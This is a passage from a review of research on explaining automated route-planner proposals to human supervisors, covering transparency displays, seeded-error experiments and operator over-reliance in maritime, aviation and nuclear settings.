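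Full explanations have no foil, so the foil cannot directly explain why they lowered confidence in these two scenarios, but a related problem might. The drone's full explanation mentions the low battery but not why charging was more urgent than guiding the responder. A participant who got no explanation could assume there was a good reason, while one who read a list of reasons that left it out might have begun to doubt there was one.

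A ship's supervisor could have the same experience. If she wonders why the planner did not slow down, an accurate comparison with holding course does not help her. Most of the officers wanted to choose the foil themselves. If the interface does not allow that, it should at least name the foil. The pancake explanation did not, so readers could not tell that the program had answered a different question.

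### When people want more detail

People do not always prefer the shorter explanation. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied a program that infers events such as illegal fishing from ship movements and written reports. The program records every step of its reasoning, and the researchers shortened this record with three operations:

1. Remove purely logical steps and repeated facts.
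2. Remove the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion.
3. Remove background knowledge, such as the location of ports.

Each operation produces a shorter layer, so a user could start with the shortest and open the longer ones as needed. In the experiment, 123 online participants compared explanations in pairs and rated how understandable, detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy each one was. The researchers analysed responses from 111 of them.

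Participants usually rated the longer explanation higher, but not when the extra material was obvious. The complete record scored no better than the version without repeated facts and logical steps, and 65% of participants thought it added nothing helpful. Some background knowledge was useful, but some was trivial, such as the statement in one explanation of a heatwave that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25. The general rules helped most, because they showed how separate facts led to the conclusion.

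Five people with a defence background gave similar ratings. They wanted the program to leave out repetition, common sense and trivial steps, but most used the rules, shown as footnotes, to confirm what they already believed. One expert found a footnote essential because the program's definition of illegal fishing did not require any fish. Experts who know the subject well can therefore still need a definition when the program uses a familiar term in an unfamiliar way.

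Different tasks may explain why these ratings seem to conflict with the lower ratings Narayanan and colleagues found for longer explanations. Narayanan and colleagues' participants had to use every explanation to answer a question, and speed was one of their goals. Blom and colleagues asked people to judge explanations side by side, with about 20 minutes for six pairs, and did not measure whether the extra detail improved any decision. A navigator might also prefer the longer version when choosing a display in an office but the shorter one when a ferry is approaching.

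More detail can affect trust differently than it did with the robot and drone. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues on clinical decision support, in which very detailed explanations raised trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

### Showing how the planner searched

Instead of giving reasons for a route, a display can show the search that produced it. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, designed six levels of detail, each of which adds to the one before:

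- Level 0 shows the chosen path.
- Level 1 adds the area in which the planner may search, given limits such as the range of a battery.
- Level 2 adds the grid or random points into which the planner divides this area.
- Level 3 adds the points that the planner examined.
- Level 4 adds the search tree, the branching lines that connect these points into possible paths.
- Level 5 adds an animation of the search, which the user can pause and rewind.

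From level 3 onwards, a user can click on a point to see how much longer a path through it would be. To calculate this without searching again, the program takes the path the planner already found to that point and adds the planner's estimate for the rest of the way. If there is an obstacle the planner did not reach, the real path could be longer than shown. An operator should therefore treat the figure as an estimate, and an interface could have the planner complete the path before she selects it.

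Forty people who were not experts in path planning tried levels 1 to 5 in the laboratory. Each used either a planner that searches a grid or one that samples random points, and could add or remove obstacles to see how the path changed. At higher levels, they understood the details of the planner more correctly and confidently. Some levels confused them, especially when the planner behaved unexpectedly. The planner that samples random points may have been easier to understand.

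All participants went through the levels in the same order, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. An operator can also understand the search without being able to check its result. For example, a navigator can see from a search tree that the planner never examined a channel she had in mind, but not that a ship's position is out of date.

### The computing cost of extra detail

Displaying a planner's search can slow the planner down. Zou and Borst measured this on about 230,000 standard problems. With A*, the search method described earlier, building a complete tree at every step added between 15 and 69 times the original running time. Recording only the new branches at each step added 17% to 25%, and the program could assemble the trees afterwards if a user asked for them. The added time was far smaller for the methods that sample random points.

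The delay matters more when the planner is already slow. If the highest ratio applied to the air traffic planner that takes 3.69 milliseconds per path, building every tree would take about a quarter of a second, which a controller would hardly notice. At the same ratio, a planner that already needs several seconds would miss any useful deadline. Recording the branches first makes sense in either case, because the operator gets the route almost as quickly and can still ask how the planner found it.

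### Maps, text and the order of information

None of these experiments compared a map overlay with text that had the same content. Zou and Borst chose a visual display because a search takes place in space and time, which is a reasonable argument. Lage and colleagues tried several text layouts in pilot tests and found that separate rules were easier to follow than paragraphs, and that layout affected both speed and accuracy. They kept the most accurate version, which put the condition before the conclusion in each rule and used colour to distinguish the two.

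A map is probably better for anything with a location, such as the planned track, shallow water or the ship that caused a turn. Text is better for facts without a location, such as the age of a position report or the assumption that a ferry will hold its course. A display could also put short notes on the map, such as "position three minutes old" beside the ferry, so that the operator does not have to match a sentence with a symbol.

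These studies did not directly test the order of information either. Zou and Borst show the path first and then the process behind it. The layered ship display by van de Merwe and colleagues uses a similar order, which lets an operator in a hurry stop after the first layer. But she then sees the planner's answer before she has looked at the traffic, and may look only for reasons to agree with it.

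A bottom-up display would show the traffic and the limits first and the proposal last. That could help the operator form her own view, but it would delay the proposal when time is short. Researchers could compare bottom-up and top-down displays by giving navigators the same encounters and information in opposite orders, with deliberate errors in some of the inputs. If the bottom-up order helped navigators catch more errors, it might be worth using for ocean routes, which people can review over several minutes.

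### Showing explanations live, on request or afterwards

In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) propose separate displays for live work and for later review. Their agent, Mallard, is part of Project Bluebird and works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes. Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic, looks for conflicts and tries solutions from a ranked list, such as moving two aircraft into parallel lanes or having one descend. After each change, it simulates the whole sector again to check for new conflicts.

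During live work, the controller would see the planned paths, the points at which Mallard expects to issue instructions, the clearances ready for review, and alerts with suggested solutions. The reasons would be available on request. For training and review, a more detailed display would show the conditions and actions in each aircraft's plan. It would also have a timeline of every conflict, showing how Mallard classified it, which solution Mallard selected and how the plans changed.

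Kent and colleagues argue that this much detail would overload a controller during routine work. Their division resembles the one Endsley draws between transparency and explanation. They have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet evaluated them with controllers. In early walkthroughs, UK controllers found that Mallard's decisions broadly matched their own reasoning, but the controllers were reviewing the agent's logic, not the displays.

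The review display could also correct a false impression of how Mallard decides. The agent stops at the first complete safe plan it finds. If a controller asks why it did not have an aircraft climb, the true answer may be that it never tried a climb because a solution higher on the list had worked. An explanation that compared the costs of the two would be false. A controller who learned this in training would know that an untried alternative might be better.

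However, later review cannot help with the decision at hand, and an operator who has misread the situation may not ask for reasons. A developer could always show the few facts that might change the decision, such as an old position report or a very small margin, and provide the rest on request. Operators also sometimes have time to read more during live work. In one of Kent and colleagues' examples, two aircraft will come into conflict in about 13 minutes, which leaves the controller time to examine the reasons. The amount of detail could therefore depend on the time left before the response deadline.

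### How far the results apply to trained operators

Operators know more than the participants in most of these experiments, so they should be able to read some explanations faster. A navigator does not need a definition of "give way" and can recognise a crossing situation from the chart. The times that Lage and colleagues measured for their rules about aliens are therefore a poor estimate of reading times on a ship's bridge. The finding that new concepts slow readers down is more likely to apply to operators, because an index or category that a developer has just invented is as new to an expert as to anyone else.

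Expertise also affects which details are useful. The participants in Winikoff's experiment already knew how to make pancakes, so they needed little help to judge the robot, which may be why explanations worked no better than having none. The result may not apply to an encounter with five ships, where even an expert cannot easily work out why the planner chose a particular turn.

Like most controllers, Zou and Borst's participants did not know how search algorithms work. But controllers have firm expectations about how aircraft should move, and unexpected behaviour was a main source of confusion in the experiment. A search display might confuse controllers more often than it confused the participants, or it might help them find real faults that a lay person would miss.

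The difference in available time should worry developers most. Lay participants could take longer over long explanations, with little loss of accuracy, but a supervisor with one minute to respond cannot. If she needs 40 seconds to understand the traffic and reach the controls, she has 20 seconds left for the explanation. At 240 words a minute, that is enough to read 80 words once, but not to check any of them against the chart.

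## Simulator experiments with trained operators

In a simulator, researchers can give trained operators a realistic task and a deadline while controlling what the display shows. Navigators, military pilots and nuclear control-room crews have performed simulated tasks in studies of transparency. Most of these experiments compared a display that showed more of the automation's state, plans or reasoning with one that showed less. Few separately tested the effect of showing the reasons for a single proposal, so a developer who wants to explain a proposed route has to work out which results apply.

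### Navigators reading a collision avoidance display

Van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment with 34 navigators comes closest to the task of a ship's supervisor. The navigators interpreted information displayed by an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, and the researchers varied the system's transparency and the complexity of the traffic. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

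Before designing the displays, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need to avoid collisions, then developed the designs in workshops with five. This preparation may help explain why awareness changed without extra workload. If a display marks the ship that a navigator would have looked for anyway, reading it replaces some of her searching. A developer who displays whatever the planner stores might not get the same result.

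The finding on workload is less certain than the one on awareness. If every navigator used every display, a sample of 34 would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change equal to half the standard deviation of the individual changes, but would often miss a smaller one. The navigators' task was also narrower than a supervisor's, because they had to interpret the display, while a supervisor must also decide whether to accept the proposal.

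### A suggested route with no reasons

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested whether navigators could understand a suggested route from the chart alone. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, worked in a full-mission simulator with a 120-degree view from the bridge, radar, an autopilot and two electronic charts.

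The researchers told the students that they were supervising eight autonomous ships from a remote centre and could not follow each one in detail. When a ship raised a red flag, a student went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. One of the charts showed the suggested route as a dotted red line, and the autopilot followed it unless the student intervened. The eight scenarios came from real traffic in a Norwegian fjord, where the ship had to cross a ferry route.

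An experienced navigator had drawn all the routes in advance, but the students believed that they came from an AI system. In four scenarios, the suggested route was deliberately worse than an available alternative, although it would not have caused a collision. The students then rated the system on scales that the researchers converted to 0–100:

| Question | Average rating | Range |
|---|---|---|
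| How important is it to understand the reasoning? | 87 | 65–100 |
| How easy was it to understand how the system arrived at its suggestion? | 59 | 21–78 |
| How trustworthy was the system? | 58 | 32–71 |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44 | 16–75 |
| How well did you understand how it builds its picture of the situation? | 40 | 11–69 |

These averages are imprecise. For the question about critical decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 65. The ratings also mix students' opinions of the display with their opinions of the routes, because every student used the same display and half of the routes were poor.

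The interviews are more informative. The students said they could usually use the traffic and the COLREGs to work out the reason for a suggestion, but five of them found this much harder when the system had to consider more than one ship.

In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The system suggested passing behind one ship, then turning to port to leave more room for the other, but students thought it was suggesting a turn to port that would pass ahead of both. Because they had misunderstood the manoeuvre itself, a sentence giving the reason for it might only have confused them further. A line on a chart shows where the ship will go but not when, so the students had to estimate where the other two ships would be when their own ship reached each point.

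All seven students asked for a function that would fast-forward the situation, like the one that navigators valued in Wärtsilä's AIM system. They also proposed two animations, one showing the outcome of the suggested manoeuvre and one showing what would happen if the ship did nothing. Together, these would be a contrastive explanation, with taking no action as the foil. Four students wanted to know which COLREG rules the system had applied and why, three wanted it to mark the ships it had considered, and two wanted several options in order of priority.

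Madsen and colleagues showed that displaying only the route can mislead people who know the traffic rules, but they did not test how much additions such as an animation or a stated reason would help.

### Transparency and consent in an aviation task

A system that proposes a route usually waits for the operator's consent, and the effect of asking for consent is easy to confuse with the effect of explaining the proposal. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, varied the two separately. Their participants were 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They worked on a desktop computer, without a realistic cockpit, and had four tasks to do at once:

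- respond to warning lights within five seconds
- tune a radio when they heard their own callsign
- keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- keep two fuel tanks near a set level

An automated assistant could take over any task. The researchers set it to score about 80%, or 85% on the joystick task, so that it performed about as well as a beginner or slightly better. The assistant estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress and acted when the estimate crossed an upper or lower threshold.

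With voluntary handoff, the assistant suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the assistant made the change itself and the aviator could not overrule it. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some of the assistant's decision-making. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, and the researchers balanced the order.

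The table shows the averages. The researchers measured perception, comprehension and projection with SAGAT questions scored from 0 to 1. The last column gives partial eta squared (ηp²), the share of variation that the choice of display accounts for after setting aside the other factors and the differences between people.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Effect of display (ηp²) |
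|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 0.46 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 0.00 (not significant) |

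Most of the averages that Vogl and colleagues report contradict their conclusion that transparency increased workload and reduced situation awareness. With the transparent display, the aviators multitasked more efficiently, responded better to the warning lights and scored more than twice as high on projection. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, and the workload ratings were almost identical. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default in flight.

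The contradiction probably arose because the researchers reversed the performance scores, so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and then seem to have interpreted some of them as if higher still meant better. They appear to have made a similar mistake with situation awareness. Projection has a weight of −2.03 in the combined score they calculated to separate the two displays, so worse projection raises the score. The opaque display scored higher, which fits its poor projection results, but they took the higher score as a sign of better projection. Mislabelled columns in the original data could also explain the contradiction, though the weights agree with the published averages.

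In the overall tests, transparency had a significant effect on the combined measures of workload (p = 0.002) and of awareness (p = 0.005). These tests use statistical composites whose direction is arbitrary, so they show that the displays led to different results but not which display was better.

The gain in multitasking efficiency also calls for caution, because the effect of 0.92 is extremely large, yet average scores on the joystick and fuel tasks differed by less than two points out of 100 between the displays. The coefficient may therefore reflect how the software calculates efficiency as much as how well the aviators worked.

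Voluntary handoff strongly improved comprehension, which averaged 0.84 compared with 0.64 for forced handoff (ηp² = 0.63). For one comprehension question, the aviators had to say which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Those who had operated the switches themselves would remember this more easily, which may partly explain the result. Radio scores were also much higher with voluntary handoff (69 against 44), but perception scores were lower (0.56 against 0.64), perhaps because the aviators had to give some of their attention to the suggestions.

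The voluntary conditions are more relevant to a planner that needs approval. There, the transparent display raised projection from 0.36 to 0.54 and lowered comprehension only from 0.85 to 0.82. When the assistant acted without consent, the display lowered comprehension much more, from 0.70 to 0.57.

Neither factor significantly changed the aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire. Vogl and colleagues also tracked the aviators' eyes and treated time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust. Time spent looking at the fuel task averaged 13% with voluntary handoff and 26% with forced handoff, and they interpret the lower figure as better-calibrated trust. But an assistant that scores only 80% needs watching, so the aviators who looked less may have relied on it too much.

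### Component automation and procedure automation in nuclear plants

A nuclear control room contains many small automatic functions that can change the plant without a command from the crew. For example, an interlock might stop a pump from starting until a valve is open. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested the effect of making such functions visible to licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the operation of an entire plant.

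In two experiments, the displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers, protections and other automation that acts on individual components, and the crews' performance improved. In the other experiment, the automation carried out whole operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did not find the same benefits there. They advise developers not to assume that transparency will help with software agents just because it helps with component automation.

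Their advice matters for route planners, which resemble both kinds of automation. A hard limit is like an interlock, because a single condition blocks an action and a display can mark where it applies. A complete route is more like a procedure, since each leg depends on the others and no single component accounts for the whole. Showing that a shallow bank blocks the direct course may therefore be easier to do well than explaining a sequence of six turns.

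The experiments do not show why the results differed. Procedure automation does more, so the crew has more to follow, which may explain the difference. Its separate displays may also have drawn attention away from the plant. A developer could test these explanations by presenting the same information about a procedure in two ways, on a separate display and beside the components it affects.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

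Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls them "seeing into" and "seeing through". An operator can see into automation when its goals, activities and inner workings are visible. She sees through it when it works so unobtrusively that she feels she is dealing directly with the task, as with a well-designed remote control system. To avoid confusion, the paper suggests calling the first kind "apparency".

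Their example of useful see-through automation is electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a loss of traction without telling the driver how. The driver has no decision to make, and explaining the correction as it happens would distract her from the road. They also cite a 2009 experiment at HAMMLAB, a Norwegian control-room laboratory, as evidence that showing operators the automation's inner workings can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

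An operator who must approve a route needs to see at least enough of the planner to check the proposal, but not necessarily every part of it. The program that smooths the track between two waypoints, for example, could stay hidden as long as the smoothing never takes the ship closer to a hazard. If it might, the operator should see the smoothed track and its smallest margin from any hazard.

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding. Operators with full comprehension understand how the automation works inside, while minimal comprehension means the automation is invisible to them. At the middle level, "attainable comprehension", operators get the means to form a simplified rationale for otherwise opaque automation. Most route explanations support this middle level, because they identify the drawback or limit that decided the choice without showing the whole search.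 Skraaning and colleagues found no explicit method of designing for attainable comprehension, although they think developers could adapt existing methods.

They say a simplified rationale is meant to justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. That purpose is too narrow for route approval, where the operator also needs to see any reason to reject the proposal.

### What the reviews found

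Reviews of transparency experiments agree most about workload. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) examined five studies of autonomous systems. Skraaning and colleagues later assessed experiments that used the three-level SAT model. Neither review was limited to professional operators.

| Outcome | Bhaskara | Skraaning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
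| Task performance | Generally better when the agent gave its reasoning; worse with further information in some experiments | Sometimes better, but without a consistent improvement from level to level |
| Workload | No apparent effect | Mostly weak and not significant; one study found large effects on some ratings |
| Situation awareness | Measured in only one study, which found a gain that disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty | Small gains in one study, no effect in another, and no results in three others |
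| Response time | No apparent effect | Not assessed |
| Trust | Inconsistent | Convincing gains in one study, gains in only part of the data in another |

The two columns are not independent, because the reviews share several studies. For example, the only study in Bhaskara's review that measured situation awareness is also the one in which Skraaning and colleagues found small gains. They report its effect sizes as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large, so they probably meant 0.06 to 0.07.

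Skraaning and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not validate the SAT model. They note that designers have assigned the same kind of information to different SAT levels, an inconsistency that Bhaskara and colleagues also noted in 2020. They recommend adding a baseline condition, since comparing one SAT level with another cannot show whether either is better than an ordinary display.

The review in van de Merwe's dissertation is more favourable. It covers 17 experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them. When people responded to proposals or supervised agents, the overall trend was towards better situation awareness and performance with no added workload. Approving a route is a form of responding to a proposal, so this trend is encouraging for developers of route planners.

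However, a trend shows the usual direction of an effect, not its size. The review also included only peer-reviewed articles, and experiments that find no effect are often harder to publish. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used the word "transparency" for very different kinds of information. Vogl and colleagues showed aviators an estimate of their own workload. Van de Merwe's displays showed traffic and planned manoeuvres, and the nuclear displays showed information about the plant's automation. An aviator who knows the threshold at which the assistant acts can tell when it will act, but not whether its choice of task is sensible. A route explanation has to help operators judge whether the system's choice is sensible, so the aviators' results are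 weak evidence for or against such explanations.

The same type of information can have opposite effects. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, participants trusted an agent more only when it showed its uncertainty. In another, showing its reasoning raised trust but showing its uncertainty did not. Uncertainty information also came with higher usability ratings in one study and lower ratings in another. The wording and layout may explain part of this. Operators can easily use a margin such as "900 metres, give or take 100", but with a confidence score of 72% they have to guess what might go wrong.

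The busier operators are, the less time they have to read an explanation. Vogl and colleagues' aviators had five seconds to respond to each warning light, so a two-second look at another panel could take 40% of that time. A supervisor with only one encounter to assess can spare those two seconds, unless another ship needs attention. Developers should therefore test an explanation at the busiest moment at which it could appear, as well as when the operator can give the encounter full attention.

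Workload ratings can fail to reflect this distraction. People often keep their effort roughly constant and let performance on one task slip, so two displays can receive the same rating even though one distracts the operator. The aviators' ratings hardly differed between displays, but their comprehension and projection scores changed considerably. Measuring performance on every task at once would show where the operators' attention had gone.

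Experience with the display also matters. The aviators had to score at least 60% on each task in training, then did four short practice runs before the main sessions. That is enough to learn what a panel contains, but probably not to get into the habit of checking it at the right moments. Madsen and colleagues' students had only eight encounters. A new display may look better or worse in a short experiment than it would after a month of use. Vogl and colleagues recommend longer studies because trust may change as people gain experience with a system.

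Some displays differed in more than the kind of information they showed. The aviators' transparent panel also let them adjust how the assistant made its decisions, so any benefit might have come from the extra control. In displays that follow the SAT model, each higher level usually adds to the one below, so it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the kind of information or the amount.

An experiment on route explanations could avoid both problems by giving navigators the same controls and the same encounters with three versions of a display:

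- the proposed route alone
- the route with the limit that decided it and the margin
- the route with an equal number of other true facts, such as the length of each leg

If navigators made better decisions with the limit and margin than with the leg lengths, the improvement would be due to the content of the added information, not its amount. If both additions made them slower than the route alone did, the researchers could also estimate how much time the extra reading took.

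The results also depend on what researchers ask to measure situation awareness. Vogl and colleagues tested projection partly by asking how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which came every 30 seconds. Someone could answer that well without predicting what the assistant would do. Researchers studying navigators who review a route should instead ask about facts that could change the navigators' decision, such as which ship will pass closest, how old its position report is and what the planner will do if that ship turns.

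## Experiments in which the system is sometimes wrong

If every avoidance manoeuvre a planner proposes is sound, an operator who accepts them all without reading them gets the same perfect score as one who checks each against the radar. Researchers can distinguish the two only when some proposals are wrong. A good planner makes few mistakes, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps operators check the planner's proposals usually have to plant errors.

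### Designing the errors and counting the responses

A seeded error should resemble the mistakes the planner makes, such as using an old position report or missing a shoal. The operator also needs some way to detect it from the information available, or the experiment will measure luck. The explanation should be the one the planner would have produced from its faulty calculation, because a correct explanation would contradict the wrong route and reveal the error.

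*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* is a 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats with automatic cues. It measures misuse (over-reliance) as the share of wrong cues that participants accepted, and disuse (under-reliance) as the share of correct cues that they rejected. Both shares include only the cues that a participant saw. On a ship that carries out its planned manoeuvre unless the supervisor intervenes, a wrong proposal that the supervisor never looks at still goes ahead, so researchers should count it as accepted.

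Experiments also need to report separately how often operators accept correct proposals and how often they reject wrong ones, because overall accuracy can be higher for a careless operator than for a careful one. Suppose a planner is right 90% of the time. An operator who accepts everything is 90% accurate, while one who accepts 90% of the correct proposals and rejects 80% of the wrong ones is only 89% accurate. Over 1,000 proposals, however, the first operator accepts 100 errors and the second only 20. The second also rejects 90 correct proposals, but a needless rejection may waste a few minutes, whereas an accepted error may lead to the loss of the ship.

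### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

Loft, Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run experiments with seeded errors, in which participants choose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. Each vehicle has three numbers: its travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The weights on these numbers vary by mission (80%, 10% and 10%, for example), and hazards on a vehicle's path change its numbers. An automated adviser called the Recommender does the calculation and proposes a vehicle. The calculation is similar to a route planner's weighted cost function, but with only two candidates.

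When the Recommender is wrong, it has missed a hazard or miscalculated its effect. The low-transparency display shows its proposal and the weights. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle it rates better on each measure, with bar charts of the calculation and a symbol for every hazard it included. A missed hazard has no symbol but still appears on the map, so a participant can find the error by comparing the two. In about a tenth of the cases where the advice was right, the calculation contained a harmless mistake, which discouraged participants from rejecting a proposal as soon as they noticed anything wrong.

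*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports one of these experiments. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compares high transparency with a medium level that showed the bar charts without the hazards behind them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes two more. Nearly all the participants were students, with average ages between 20 and 25, although Gegoff and colleagues also recruited from the local community. The table shows how results changed from the less transparent display to the more transparent one.

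| Experiment | Participants | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 |
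| Tatasciore and colleagues, first | 73 | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured separately |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second | 88 | Significantly higher | No significant change | Significantly faster | No significant change |

For Gegoff and colleagues, the acceptance figures count only cases in which participants also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

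The more transparent display helped people accept good advice without slowing them down, but it did not help them catch bad advice. In the experiment with 131 students, 75 of every 100 recommendations were correct. With the more transparent display, students rejected about 7 correct recommendations per 100 missions, down from about 10, but they still accepted about 7 wrong ones. Each student saw 25 wrong recommendations with each display, so an improvement of 20 percentage points in catching them would have been obvious.

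Signal detection theory has a measure for the tendency to agree with advice whether or not it is right:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In the same experiment, c moved from −0.25 to −0.39 with more transparency, where a negative value means a bias towards accepting. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined six of the group's experiments. Higher transparency increased correct acceptances, sensitivity (d′), trust and the bias towards accepting. It reduced decision time and workload, but had no reliable effect on correct rejections.

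The layout of the display may explain part of this. It marks the better vehicle on each measure, so participants can take a shortcut and add up the weights of the measures on which the proposed vehicle is marked as better. This works well when the Recommender is right, but if it has missed a hazard, the markings may be wrong too, and participants will notice only if they check the map again. A ship's display that marks the safest route in green could encourage the same habit.

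### Reliable advisers and confident ones

Gegoff and colleagues also varied how often the Recommender was right. With medium transparency, participants accepted less of its correct advice when it was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. High transparency removed this difference, probably because participants could judge each recommendation separately instead of relying on the Recommender's record.

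Even with the most transparent display, participants rejected only 65% of the wrong advice from the 90% reliable adviser, compared with 76% from the 65% reliable one. The evidence for this difference is modest. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to be one-sided, which would make the usual two-sided value about 0.04, and the overall test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant (p = 0.12). Each participant with the 90% reliable adviser also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. The direction of the difference still matters for ships, because a planner fit for use at sea should be wrong far less than 10% of the time.

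In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, confidence labels changed how willing students were to agree with the Recommender but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. About half of the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned in training meant 90% or 60%. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of the correct advice when confidence was lower. The group with labels did no better overall than the group without them.

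McGuirl and Sarter had found a clearer benefit in 2006, when pilots deciding how to respond to ice on the aircraft relied less on wrong advice if they could see the system's current confidence. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that low-confidence advice in that study was correct only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. A route planner's low-confidence proposals will usually be better than that. Its confidence can also be badly wrong when its data lack an important fact. If a new wreck is missing from the data, the planner's confidence in a route across it may be just as high.

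### People who can ask for more detail

Several designs described earlier would give reasons only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea by letting participants choose between the low- and high-transparency displays for each mission. They expected people who asked for the details to study them more closely.

Participants chose the detailed display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and did not clutter the screen. Twelve of the 73 people in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. Having the choice did not improve their use of the advice compared with either fixed display.

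In the first experiment, people asked for details more often on missions they had rated difficult, but not significantly more often on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. This supports the concern that a supervisor who mistakes a difficult encounter for a simple one will not ask for the reasons. The experiments cannot show whether asking helped on a particular mission, because people asked more often on the difficult ones.

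### Faulty routes

Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, used a task closer to route selection. They recruited 247 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to assign trucks to delivery regions and earn as much revenue as possible. For each of four maps, a simulated adviser proposed a solution, which the participant could correct. The proposals achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible result.

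Participants trusted the perfect adviser more than the worst one, and ranked the advisers roughly in order of quality. Yet their own solutions were significantly worse with any of the three faulty advisers than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the adviser's proposal, starting from it and not moving far enough away. But the difference may have a simpler explanation, because anyone who copied the perfect adviser got a perfect score. Scores would therefore be higher with that adviser even if the faulty proposals did no harm. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no group working without advice.

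People who said they were familiar with route planning trusted the advisers more and were slightly less accurate (r = −0.23 between familiarity and accuracy). These were online workers rating themselves, so the result is weak evidence about professional dispatchers. Some participants had first read a description of the algorithm, as text, a flowchart or worked tables. Frame and colleagues report which description people preferred but not whether any of them helped people correct more routes.

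Two older studies did use professionals. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues had 30 airline pilots change routes during a flight with one of three versions of a planning tool. One version led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change. If the researchers divided the pilots evenly, only ten used each version, so the ratio is based on a few decisions. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) combines evidence from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. It concludes that a recommendation shown early in a person's evaluation influences how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor recommendation could strongly influence experts to make a poor decision.

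This is the best available reason to test a display that shows the traffic and limits before the proposal. It also suggests that reasons added to the planner's early proposal may come too late, because the proposal has already started to shape how the operator sees the situation.

Operators might stay more critical if they did part of the planning themselves. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy cite earlier aviation research in which people removed from route creation became complacent. They recommend tools for sensitivity analysis, which let operators change part of a route and see how its cost changes. Their 34 participants, mostly graduate students, planned walks for astronauts on the Moon. Some adjusted parts of a path in this way, while others generated a whole new one. On a ship, if a supervisor moves a waypoint and the predicted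 passing distance hardly changes, they learn that the waypoint's exact position matters little.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail to help because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If checking a recommendation with its explanation takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch, people will either do all that work or accept the recommendation on trust.

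A few statements about a route show the difference:

| Invented statement | What the operator can compare it with | What remains unchecked |
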